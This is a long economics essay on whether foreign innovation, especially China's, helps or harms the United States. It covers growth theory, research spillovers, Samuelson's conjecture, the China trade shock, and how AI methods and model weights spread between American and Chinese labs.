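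Japan's stagnation is poor evidence that fears about China, which now lie behind American controls on advanced chips, will fade as fears about Japan did. The stagnation had causes of its own, and the Japanese case is a poor guide to security fears. Japan had American troops on its soil and depended on an American promise to defend it. By Powell's reasoning, the gap between the two countries should hardly have mattered, because neither was going to use force against the other. Officials worried about it anyway, which suggests they would worry more about a rival they might have to fight. Japan's dependence also gave Washington leverage, which helps to explain why Japan accepted limits on its cars, minimum prices for its chips and a partner for its fighter. Japan also had about half as many people as America, so it would have needed twice the income per head to match the American economy in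 size. China has its own nuclear forces and does not depend on Washington for its defence. With about four times America's population, it could match the American economy at a quarter of the income per head.

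## How ideas cross borders, 1990 to today

China's population makes it a larger rival than Japan ever was, but it also gives China more potential inventors. Unlike an airliner order, an invention is something every country can have at once. The strongest argument that innovation is positive-sum starts from this property, called nonrivalry.

### A disk drive and the ability to add

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) distinguished rivalry from excludability. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A loaf of bread is both. A design is nonrival, but its owner may still exclude others through a patent, secrecy or encryption. Romer therefore described technology as nonrival and partially excludable.

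Romer's example was a computer disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time on the design, then builds a \$10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need a second design. The ability to add is also a kind of knowledge, but it exists only in people's heads. Teaching the second person takes as much work as teaching the first, and nobody who has the ability can be in two places at once. Economists call this kind of knowledge human capital, and it is rival.

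In Romer's model, growth depends on a country's human capital and not on its population, so a huge home market would not by itself have made China or India inventive. The model also implied that a lasting increase in the number of researchers would make growth permanently faster, a prediction that has not held up. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s.

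Jones's version of the theory allows for ideas becoming harder to find:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easy discoveries are running out.

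Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of ideas, $g$:

$$g = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

If $\phi$ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows steadily, $g$ eventually settles at a constant. The equation then gives the level of ideas:

$$A = \left(\frac{\delta}{g}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\phi}} L^{\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}}$$

In the long run, the stock of ideas rises in proportion to $L^{\lambda/(1-\phi)}$. American data roughly fit $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$, which makes the exponent one third. Doubling the world's researchers then raises the stock of ideas by about 26%, since $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$. This result does not depend on where the researchers live. If China had a quarter of the world's researchers and doubled their number, the world total would rise by 25% and the stock of ideas by about 8%, for Americans as much as for the Chinese.

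The gain arrives slowly. Suppose ideas are growing by 1% a year when the number of researchers doubles. Growth jumps to 2%, then falls halfway back to its old rate in about 14 years. By then the level of ideas is about 10% higher than it would have been without the doubling, and after 50 years about 21% higher.

Jones applies this to China and India, each of which has about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. If development there eventually tripled the number of researchers in the world, incomes would end up 44% higher. If it increased the number sevenfold, they would end up 91% higher. Achieving half of either gain within a century would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) lists the rise of the two countries among the few forces that could offset a slowdown in American growth.

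American researchers may still have reason to be unhappy about discoveries made in Beijing. With $\phi$ at −2, each discovery there makes the next one harder for a laboratory in Boston. Only one laboratory can get the patent, though everyone else in Boston can use the discovery.

Jones's simple model has only one good, so foreign progress can never worsen a country's terms of trade, which was the harm Hicks feared. The T-shirt and computer model allowed for that harm, but its Northerners learned nothing from the South. Jones's model also assumes that every idea reaches everyone immediately, and economists have spent three decades measuring how far that is from the truth.

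### How much gets across

Coe and Helpman (1993), in *International R&D Spillovers*, made the first influential attempt to measure how one country's research affects productivity in others. They studied 21 rich countries and Israel from 1971 to 1990, adding up each country's past business research into a domestic stock. Each country's foreign stock was the average of its trading partners' domestic stocks, weighted by how much it imported from each partner. They then measured how closely a country's productivity followed its domestic and foreign stocks.

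Productivity rose with both domestic and foreign research. In the seven largest economies, 10% more domestic research was associated with about 2.3% higher productivity, and 10% more foreign research with about 0.6%. In the smaller countries the figures were 0.8% and 1.2%, so foreign research mattered more than their own. Coe and Helpman calculated that about a quarter of the worldwide benefit of research in the seven largest economies went to their trading partners.

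That number is less certain than its fame suggests. Research and productivity both rose almost everywhere in those years, so they could be correlated without either causing the other. Keller (2004), in *International Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, notes that allowing for a general time trend cut the estimated foreign effect by about 60%. Keller had also shown that a plain average of other countries' research worked about as well as one weighted by imports, which casts doubt on trade as the channel. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2008), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, addressed some of these problems with data from 24 countries up to 2004 and better statistical methods. They still found a foreign effect, though it was smaller in some versions after they accounted for schooling.

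The most awkward result for the positive-sum view is that American productivity tended to fall as other countries accumulated research. Luintel and Khan reported this in *Are International R&D Spillovers Costly for the United States?*, which examined ten rich countries separately over 1965 to 1999. They found that the effects differed too much between countries for pooling the data to be valid. They attributed the American decline to rivals catching up and taking markets and investment from American firms.

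This would be an absolute loss, but the finding rests on 35 yearly observations of one country, whose productivity stagnated from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, for reasons economists still argue about, while research in Japan and Europe boomed. The productivity measure is also a problem. Statisticians usually calculate productivity from the value of sales, and Keller warns that this can confuse efficiency with high mark-ups. If Toyota forced Detroit to cut its prices, Detroit's measured productivity could fall even though its engineers knew as much as before. America would have lost some rents, as in Brander and Spencer's model, but American car buyers would have gained from the lower prices.

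Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum reached a different answer by using patents filed abroad to trace flows of ideas among the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Patenting an invention abroad costs money, so inventors tend to do it only where they expect someone to use the invention. *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1994) estimated that about half of American productivity growth came from foreign technology. American inventors earned 98% of their revenue at home, so they collected very little from the foreigners who used their ideas.

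*International Technology Diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1999) estimates that research done abroad was about two-thirds as potent as research done at home. It attributes about 60% of productivity growth in the United States to the country's own research, compared with 35% in Japan and between 11% and 16% in the three European countries it covers. These estimates come from a model, and a different model might change them a good deal. If they are roughly right, the United States was getting a large part of its productivity growth from foreign research while it was in disputes with Japan over chips and fighter jets.

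It is less clear whether Americans get as much from Chinese research. China's share of the world's scientific papers rose from about 5% in 2000 to 26% in 2018, and chemistry is one of its strongest fields. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, found that American chemists cite Chinese papers half as often as papers from other countries. Quality explains part of the gap, but after controlling carefully for it, they still found 28% fewer American citations. Only Chinese chemists with unusually deep American networks overcame some of the gap.

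Even with a 28% discount, most of the flow gets through. The rest is a loss to American chemists, who miss useful work in public journals. Citations are also a poor measure of value, because they show that someone used a paper but not what the use was worth. They can also make Chinese research look stronger than it is. In *Paper Tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found that Chinese researchers favour work from their own country more than researchers in any other major country do. That weakens one piece of Jones's evidence that China has reached the frontier, which is that Tsinghua University in Beijing produced more highly cited science and engineering papers from 2013 to 2016 than any other university.

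### What slows an idea down

Distance limits the spread of ideas, or at least it used to. Keller studied how research in the five largest economies affected industries in nine other rich countries, most of them smaller, and found that the effect halved with every 1,200 kilometres. Research 3,600 kilometres away therefore had an eighth of the effect of research next door. At the roughly 9,500 kilometres between San Francisco and Beijing, the effect would be less than half a percent. That is implausible for AI today, when people in Silicon Valley read Chinese papers within hours of their release. Keller's data are from before the internet was in wide use, and distance had already come to matter less between the late 1970s and the early 1990s.

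Distance probably stands in for something else, most likely know-how that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser from Canada. He found no team that had built a working one from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had visited or telephoned people who had already done it. David Teece examined cases in the 1970s in which companies moved technology to their own foreign subsidiaries. The transfer made up almost 20% of a project's total cost on average, even though everyone involved wanted it to work.

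This is one reason that domestic companies can learn from foreign ones. Keller and Stephen Yeaple estimated that foreign firms operating in the United States accounted for about 11% of productivity growth in American manufacturing in the years they studied. Studies of Britain found much smaller effects.

The receiving country also needs people who can understand ideas from abroad. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm's own research also helps it recognise and apply other people's discoveries. Consistent with this, Coe and colleagues found that countries with better universities, and where it is easier to do business, gain more from foreign research. So nonrivalry is not a reason for a country to stop doing its own research and rely on China's.

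Owners often try to stop their ideas from spreading. A patent makes an invention public but gives its owner a monopoly for about 20 years in each country that grants one. Secrecy has no time limit but tends to fail sooner. American firms that Edwin Mansfield surveyed in the 1980s, 100 in all, reported that rivals usually had the details of a new product within about a year. Using those details takes longer. Keller reports rates from Eaton and Kortum's model that imply an average idea took about 11 years to get from one of the five leading economies to another. If ideas improve by 1% a year, an 11-year lag leaves a country about 10% behind on whatever it takes from abroad. This gap rewards the inventor, but only for as long as the inventor keeps coming up with new ideas.

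### Bhidé and the countries that use inventions well

Amar Bhidé, then at Columbia University's business school, thought Americans worried far too much about who does the research. In *The Venturesome Economy* (2008), which drew on interviews with the heads of more than 100 start-ups, he distinguished levels of know-how. For a microprocessor, the high level is solid-state physics, the middle level is circuit design, and the ground level is the fine-tuning of a particular factory. High-level knowledge crosses borders easily. The lower levels turn it into something people can use, and much of that work has to happen near the customer.

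A country good at the lower levels therefore gains when foreigners do more of the high-level research. Bhidé believed the United States was such a country because its businesses and consumers were unusually willing to try new, unproven products, and because most of its economy consisted of services, such as shops and hospitals, that faced little foreign competition and could use whatever was best. The World Wide Web fits the argument well. Tim Berners-Lee, a British scientist, devised it in 1989 at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, and the United States surely benefited more from it than Switzerland did.

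William Nordhaus's research also supports Bhidé's argument. He estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. Competition passed most of the rest on to customers. If foreign innovators keep no larger a share, a country that buys their products gets most of the benefit without paying for the research.

Bhidé's case is weaker where a foreign company or government can withhold the invention. An American hospital can use a Chinese discovery published in a journal, but if the discovery is inside a product that only one Chinese company makes, the company can raise the price or the Chinese government can block the sale. Bhidé was also writing about prosperity, not military power. An army that uses foreign inventions well also gains from them, but its gains can make its enemies less secure. Jeffrey Ding, a political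 scientist, has since applied a similar argument about how well countries use inventions to national power.

### Which parts of AI travel

Romer's two properties sort the ingredients of a modern AI system fairly cleanly.

| Ingredient | Does one lab's use leave less for others? | Can the owner withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published techniques | No | Not after publication |
| Open weights | No | Not after release |
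| Closed weights | No | Yes, although the model's answers give some of its abilities away |
| Trained staff | Yes | Partly, through pay and contracts |
| Chips | Yes | Yes |

AI techniques have crossed the Pacific quickly in both directions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the method and the model's full reasoning secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published its weights and a paper on how to train it. DeepSeek's training method has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards the attempts that beat the group's average, so no second model is needed to judge them. Within weeks the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle was using the same method on its own models, and Nvidia used it later in 2025.

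An algorithm called Muon first went from the United States to China. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, described it in a blog post in December 2024 as a faster way to adjust a model's parameters during training. He and his collaborators had tried it on small models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, worked out how to make it stable on large ones, published the changes, and in July 2025 used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. American developers could then read how to use Muon on large models. Hume expected this kind of exchange between countries to take generations.

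Open weights transfer even more than papers do, because they contain the result of the training as well as the method. DeepSeek made some of its smaller R1 models by further training Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor released a model called Composer 2. After users noticed that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the company acknowledged it. Cursor gained from Chinese research, while OpenAI and Anthropic got a stronger competitor for programmers' business. Bhidé could cite this case as support, and so could Luintel and Khan.

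Closed model weights are a file that would work as well in Shanghai as in San Francisco, so only security keeps them from crossing borders. OpenAI stopped describing the design of its leading models in 2023, when it declined to give even the size of GPT-4. Chinese labs have published much more, so American labs can read their rivals' methods without revealing their own. Closed labs still lose some of their advantage. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. If Anthropic is right, keeping the weights secret did not stop rivals from copying some of the models' abilities.

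Chinese openness may not last. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but not those of its largest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max. Publishing is a good way for a trailing company to win users, but a leading company has less reason to do it.

Competition between nations comes closest to zero-sum over staff and chips. When Yao Shunyu left OpenAI in 2025 and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, OpenAI lost his working hours and Tencent gained them. But OpenAI kept the ideas he had contributed, so the move was not purely zero-sum. A chip in use at a Chinese data centre cannot train an American model at the same time. New factories can increase the supply of chips over several years, but the number available in any one month is nearly fixed. Compute also limits what a lab can do with freely available ideas, since a paper on how to train a trillion-parameter model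 is of little use to a lab that cannot afford to train one.

Short leads in AI can still matter, even though ideas spread quickly. R1 followed o1 by four months, far less than Eaton and Kortum's 11 years, but the size of a lead depends on how fast the field is moving as well as on how long the follower takes. If ideas improve by 1% a year, a four-month lead amounts to about a third of a percent. If some ability improved tenfold in a year, the same four months would leave the follower with less than half of what the leader had. In most commercial uses, the follower would lose some sales until it caught up. In a cyberattack the gap might matter a great deal, and nonrivalry would not help, because methods of breaking into computers are ideas too and spread like any others.

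## Samuelson's warning and the measurement of China's growth, 2004 to today

A country can keep using its inventions after a rival learns to copy them, but it may no longer be able to sell them for as much. Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote about this in 2004, when Americans were worried about call-centre and programming jobs moving to India. The South Dakotans who used to answer his questions about his credit card had lost their jobs to people in Bombay. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson, 2004), he said leading economists were "dead wrong" to tell the public that a country's winners from trade must gain more than its losers lose.

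The argument was not new, as Conversable Economist's *Evidence on the Samuelson Conjecture* (2014) notes. Hicks had argued in 1953 that American progress might harm other countries. Samuelson applied the argument to harm that another country's progress might do to America, and worked out how large the loss could be.

### The example in numbers

In Samuelson's example, the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good, and Samuelson measures a country's real income as the square root of the product of the two quantities it consumes.

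Without trade, each country puts half its workers into each good. America makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, so its income is √(100 × 25) = 50, or 0.5 per head. China makes 25 and 100, which also gives 50, or 0.05 per head. With trade, America makes only good 1 and China only good 2, and each produces 200 units. They swap half their output, so each country consumes 100 units of each good and both incomes double.

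Suppose China then becomes four times as productive in good 2, which it exports. It now makes 800 units, and the price of good 2 falls to a quarter of what it was. America gets 400 units for the same 100 of good 1, and both countries' incomes double again.

Suppose instead that China improves at good 1, America's export, from 0.05 to 0.8 per worker. An American worker can still make more of either good than a Chinese worker can. But in both countries, making one unit of good 2 now means giving up 4 units of good 1 (2 ÷ 0.5 in America and 0.8 ÷ 0.2 in China). Neither country has a comparative advantage, so trade stops and America returns to its no-trade level of 0.5.

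| | American income per head | Chinese income per head | World income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Trade | 1.0 | 0.1 | 200 |
| China reaches 0.8 in good 2, its own export | 2.0 | 0.2 | 400 |
| China reaches 0.8 in good 1, America's export | 0.5 | 0.2 | 250 |
| China reaches 0.8 in both goods | 1.0 | 0.4 | 500 |

Samuelson did not state China's income after it catches up in good 1, or world income, but both follow from his productivities, as does the whole last row. America's total income falls from 100 to 50 and China's rises from 100 to 200, so world income rises from 200 to 250. America loses everything it had gained from trade, which is about as bad as an absolute loss through trade can get, but the change is still not zero-sum. Samuelson knew that the winners always gain more than the losers lose worldwide, but he wrote that this is "some cold comfort" in a world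 of separate nations.

Samuelson admitted that an example in which all trade stops was overdramatic, and he gave a milder one in an appendix. It adds a third good, which both countries make at first, and people spend a third of their income on each good. When China doubles its productivity in the third good, American producers of that good go out of business and Americans import all of it. Trade increases, but America's income falls from 52.9 to 42.0, a loss of 20.6%, while China's rises from 52.9 to 84.0.

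### Whether the loss calls for protection, and whether it lasts

Samuelson did not recommend tariffs. He thought a democracy trying to defend itself this way would often end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot", because lobbyists would decide which industries got protection.

His three-good example supports him, because America's income would drop from 42.0 to 33.3 if it responded to China's progress by closing its borders. Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman made the general point in a comment: China's progress may shrink America's gains from trade, but giving up the remaining gains only adds to the loss. Panagariya (2005), in *Defending the Case for Free Trade*, endorsed their comment before a commission of the US Congress.

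This is a stronger argument against tariffs than against secrecy. America's loss in the example comes from what China has learned, so a government that took the example literally would try to stop China from learning it. But the government would have to predict correctly how China would use the knowledge. In the table, American income becomes either 2.0 or 0.5, depending on which good China's productivity reaches 0.8 in.

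Panagariya had also replied to the outsourcing scare in a 2004 article with Jagdish Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan. They accepted Samuelson's logic but doubted that it described the future. As China and India grew richer, they would make more of the kinds of goods America sells, but they would also buy more from America. Their trade with America would also come to resemble trade within Europe, where countries sell each other different models of the same product, such as cars. A new model from abroad gives buyers more choice and need not push down the price of what America sells.

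The three economists were less convincing about timing. When Craig Barrett, the head of Intel, warned that India and China would soon have 300 million highly skilled workers, they thought this close to ludicrous and expected it to take decades. But Barrett's number was not absurd. China's 2020 census counted 218 million people with some college education, though the quality of that education varies a great deal.

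Cheng and Zhang (2007), in *Can Productivity Progress in China Hurt the USA?*, extended Samuelson's example and questioned how long the loss would last. They agreed that growth in one country can hurt another, but concluded that continued growth is likely to benefit both in the long run. The last row of the table shows one way this can happen. If China catches up in good 1 and later improves fourfold in good 2, America recovers to 1.0, and any further progress in good 2 takes it higher. The disagreement is partly about the word "permanent", by which Samuelson meant that the loss would last only as long as the new technologies stay the same. For a worker who loses a job at 45, it matters more whether the recovery takes five years or fifty, but neither model has a time scale.

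### Why third countries change the answer

Samuelson's model has only two countries, so when China learns to make America's export, it becomes more like America, the only other seller. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) showed that adding a third country can reverse Samuelson's result.

Take two goods, computers and clothing, and let $T$ stand for how productive a country is in each. Hold China's average productivity fixed, and assume that wages in the other countries are equal and that trade costs nothing. America is then worst off when

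$$\frac{T_{China}^{computers}}{T_{China}^{clothing}} = \frac{T_{US}^{computers} + T_{other}^{computers}}{T_{US}^{clothing} + T_{other}^{clothing}}$$

Suppose America scores 4 in computers and 1 in clothing. If China is the only other country, the right-hand side is 4, and America is worst off when China's ratio is also 4, which is Samuelson's result. If a third country scores 1 in computers and 4 in clothing, the right-hand side becomes 5 ÷ 5 = 1, so America is worst off when China is equally good at both. If China's ratio then rises towards America's 4, Americans gain. Americans benefit when China differs from the average of all their suppliers, including America itself.

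To find out which case the real world resembles, di Giovanni and colleagues modeled 75 economies and 19 manufacturing industries. China was strongest in industries such as clothing, where many other countries also did well. It was weakest in industries such as office machinery and medical instruments, where few countries did well and China's productivity was about a quarter of the best in the world. The researchers then simulated two futures in which China's average productivity rises by 14%, as much as it had gained on the leading countries over the previous decade. In the first, every industry improves equally. In the second, which is the one Samuelson feared, the weakest industries catch up until China is equally far behind the leaders in all of them.

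| Change in real consumption | All industries improve equally | The weakest industries catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 74 other countries | 0.01% | 0.42% |
| United States | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| Germany | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| South Korea | 0.05% | 0.59% |
| Switzerland | 0.02% | −0.07% |
| China | 11.43% | 10.57% |

Other countries gain far more when China catches up where it is weak. Only Switzerland, Norway and Nigeria lose, each by less than a tenth of a percent. Samuelson's mechanism still has some effect, because the countries that China comes to resemble gain less than the rest.

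A separate exercise compared the actual world with one in which China did not trade at all. Trade with China made the United States, the rich country Samuelson worried about, 0.11% better off. Nine countries were worse off, among them Honduras (by 0.27%) and El Salvador (by 0.21%). Most of the nine were competing with China in textiles and clothing, and most were much poorer than the United States.

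The catch-up scenario is milder than it sounds, because it leaves China at about 39% of the best productivity in every industry. It therefore tests the effect of China becoming a decent maker of medical instruments, not the best one.

### China's growth from 1995 to 2007

Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in a later version of *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, studied China's past growth rather than simulating possible futures as di Giovanni and colleagues did. They estimated how fast productivity grew in each Chinese industry between 1995 and 2007, using a survey of all state-owned factories and the large private ones. They then calculated how incomes in other countries would have changed if only Chinese productivity had changed.

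The effects on other countries were tiny, while China's own real income more than tripled. Over the whole 12 years, Canada had the largest loss and South Korea the largest gain, each 0.23% of income. The effect on the United States was 0.00% if firms can freely enter and leave an industry, and 0.03% if they cannot.

One reason is that Americans bought little from China. Chinese goods made up 1.1% of American spending on goods and services in 2007. If they had all become 10% cheaper, Americans would have saved about 0.1% of their spending. The other reason is that Chinese productivity grew about as fast in the industries where China imported as in those where it exported, so the harm and the benefit that Hicks described roughly cancelled out.

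Hsieh and Ossa's model also allows profits to move between countries, as in the Boeing and Airbus example. In a simplified version of the model, this shift in profits reduced US income by about 0.02%. The mechanism that strategic trade theorists described in the 1980s is sound, but China's growth in these years shifted little profit.

These results are nearly as hard to reconcile with Hume's view as with Samuelson's. If a neighbour's riches promote one's own, other countries should have gained more when a country of more than a billion people tripled its income. The estimated gains are small partly because the model covers only effects that pass through trade in goods. It leaves out the ideas that foreigners may learn from Chinese researchers, which the studies of research spillovers tried to measure. It also holds the total number of jobs fixed. Hsieh and Ossa suggest reading their figures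 as orders of magnitude.

*Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy* (Huang, Kleinman and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from 1960 to 2020. It finds that China's boom reduced America's share of world output but made Americans richer, and that Japan's earlier growth did the same. In both cases America's own productivity growth mattered much more. Most of the fall in share that China caused came from the growth of China's own output. The study is good evidence that a country can grow richer while its share of world output falls. It does not test Samuelson's warning, because its model treats each economy as a single industry and so cannot show China gaining on America in particular goods.

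### The China shock

Samuelson thought his most important omission was treating everyone in a country as alike. He asked why anyone should be reassured that the winners from trade could compensate the losers if nobody was going to make them.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson looked for the losers by comparing local labour markets across the United States. A town that made furniture or clothing faced far more Chinese competition than a town that made aircraft. Imports from China might also have risen because of changes in American demand or American factories, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise that originated in China. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that the shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and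 2007, about a quarter of the total decline. MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?* puts the loss across all kinds of jobs at 2.4 million.

Those numbers are modest in an economy with more than 130 million jobs, but the losses were concentrated in a few places. Most laid-off workers did not retrain or move, though economists had expected them to. In the worst-hit areas, wages were still low and unemployment still high ten years later. According to MIT Sloan, Autor has since concluded that a local labour market needs generations to adjust. In *We Warned About the First China Shock*, Autor and Hanson (2025) return to Martinsville, Virginia, which used to call itself the sweatshirt capital of the world. Places like it are growing again, but mostly in low-wage work, and the people who lost their factory jobs have not recovered.

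Other economists dispute the totals. The method compares places, so it shows how much worse Martinsville did than a town with no furniture or clothing factories. It cannot by itself show how many jobs the country lost, because some towns may have gained. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro used a model of the whole economy and attributed only about 15% of the manufacturing losses to China. They also found gains in other sectors and regions. AEI's *You Autor Know* describes re-estimates that also produce smaller totals. Clément de Chaisemartin and Ziteng Lei allowed the effect to differ from place to place and found it small and statistically insignificant, though with a wide margin of error.

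AEI cites research finding that, from 1991 to 2011, growth in American exports to all countries created almost as many jobs as Chinese imports destroyed. But a new job in an aircraft plant in another state does not help a sewing-machine operator who stays in Martinsville. The main federal programme for workers displaced by trade has accepted no new petitions since 2022, so Samuelson's question about compensation still has no good answer.

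The China shock is also weaker evidence about innovation than people often assume. Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Chinese exports grew most in industries where China was already strong, but productivity did not grow faster in those industries, so Hsieh and Ossa suspect that lower trade barriers explain the pattern. If they are right, opening trade with a low-wage country would have eliminated many of the lost jobs even if Chinese engineers had learned nothing new.

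### Does competition from China make other countries invent less?

Hsieh and Ossa, like di Giovanni and colleagues, take every other country's technology as given, so both studies miss any effect of Chinese competition on how much Americans and Europeans invent. Thurow argued in the 1990s that foreign rivals push domestic firms to improve.

Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found support for this in a 2016 study of firms in 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. Firms facing more Chinese imports took out more patents, bought more computers and became more productive, and jobs moved towards the more technologically advanced firms. To test whether Chinese competition caused these changes, they used the removal of quotas on Chinese textiles after China joined the WTO. They estimated that this competition accounted for about 14% of Europe's technological upgrading from 2000 to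 2007. Their explanation was that a firm cannot easily get rid of its skilled workers and machines when its old product stops selling, so it gives up less by using them to develop a new one.

In 2020, Autor, Dorn, Hanson, Gary Pisano and Pian Shu found the opposite for the United States. American manufacturers that faced more Chinese competition produced fewer patents, and their research spending, sales and employment worldwide also fell. The effect on patents is hidden in a simple comparison of industries and appears only after accounting for older trends. Computer makers faced heavy Chinese competition, but their patenting had been booming since well before it arrived, while patenting was already slowing at chemical companies, which faced little competition.

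Both findings could be true. A European textile firm may be able to escape cheap competition by moving into specialised fabrics, while an American electronics firm may shrink. But the European result is less reliable. Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau re-examined the patent data in 2021 and found that the rise in patenting was not very robust to other reasonable methods.

It may be better to consider firms that compete with Chinese goods separately from firms that use them as inputs, as Philippe Aghion and colleagues did in a 2024 study of French data. Competition reduced sales, jobs and patenting, mainly at the less productive firms. Cheaper inputs seemed to help, although the effect was often too small to distinguish from zero.

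So Chinese competition probably does reduce invention at the firms that face it directly, a loss that Hsieh and Ossa's near-zero figure leaves out. The loss to the country as a whole is less clear, because engineers who leave a shrinking electronics firm may go to a software company, and the studies of manufacturers don't cover their work there. Economist Writing Every Day's *The Welfare-Productivity Tradeoff in US-China Trade* describes a model by the economist Xiao that tries to weigh the losses against the gains. In it, China's trade surplus lowers American productivity by 2.7 to 5.9 percentage points but still raises American welfare by 0.3 to 1.2 points, because Americans get cheap goods. China becomes more productive but consumes less. These figures come from a simulation and depend heavily on the assumed cost of innovation, but they show how a country can fall behind in technology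 while living better, at least for a while.

### When China is ahead

The data in most of these studies stop in 2007, when Americans associated China with cheap clothes and toys. Autor and Hanson now warn of a second China shock, in industries that America used to lead. Their essay, as quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *China Shock 2.0 and end US technological dominance*, lists aviation, AI, microprocessors, robotics and biotechnology among others. They also cite a count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which had China ahead of the United States in 57 of 64 advanced technologies in 2019 to 2023, up from 3 in 2003 to 2007. The count is based on highly cited research papers and probably overstates China's lead, because Chinese researchers cite each other unusually often, but the change would still be big after a large correction.

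Part of the older reasoning still holds for the United States. The country imported \$439 billion of goods from China in 2024, about 1.5% of its national income, and less in 2025 after new tariffs. Some Chinese goods also arrive through Vietnam or Mexico, but direct imports are so small that a change in their price cannot affect average American incomes much.

The finding that China's growth favoured neither its exports nor its imports is much less certain. Cars are the clearest example. China was a minor car exporter in 2007, but by 2023 it exported more than any other country. Germany had long relied heavily on selling cars, including to China, and in December 2024 Volkswagen agreed with its unions to cut more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030. Germany now looks much like America in Samuelson's example. Countries that import their cars benefit, since they get a cheaper product and lose no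 industry. The United States is largely outside both groups, because it exports relatively few cars and its 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars denies American drivers the savings.

Rents may also matter more this time. A T-shirt factory earns hardly any, so America lost little profit when one closed. Aircraft and advanced chips earn a lot, and if Chinese firms took those markets, the loss could be well above Hsieh and Ossa's 0.02%. Nobody can estimate that loss from data for 1995 to 2007, but it would have to be very large to outweigh the gains to everyone who buys the cheaper product.

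A summary of Autor and Hanson's essay by their research group at MIT says that America should be "playing to our strengths, not licking our wounds", with public and private money going into industries with high potential for innovation. The essay does not conclude that America should try to win back the old factories. The recommended investment implies that leadership in innovative industries is worth paying for, which Krugman had doubted in the 1990s, but it relies on America inventing more, without requiring China to invent less.

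Whether a country gains or loses from another's growth may also influence how the two behave towards each other. Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2024), in *International Friends and Enemies*, calculated how much productivity growth in each country raises or lowers income in each of the others. Using China's rise and the falling cost of air travel as natural experiments, they found that countries move closer politically to the partners whose growth benefits them. If that pattern holds, China should expect less goodwill from Germany and the United States when it competes with German carmakers and American chip designers than it had when it mostly sold both countries goods they no longer wanted to make.

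## Why AI is said to be different, 2017 to 2026

Studies of trade with China found that China's progress had done Americans little harm on average. People who describe AI as a race can accept that finding for shirts and medical instruments. They expect AI to be an exception because it can do research, including research on better AI, so the leading country might get too far ahead for others ever to catch up.

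### How AI came to be called a race

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race began with that plan, and companies quickly found uses for those fears. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones.

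Under President Biden, several senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance. This belief was one reason for the chip controls that began in October 2022.

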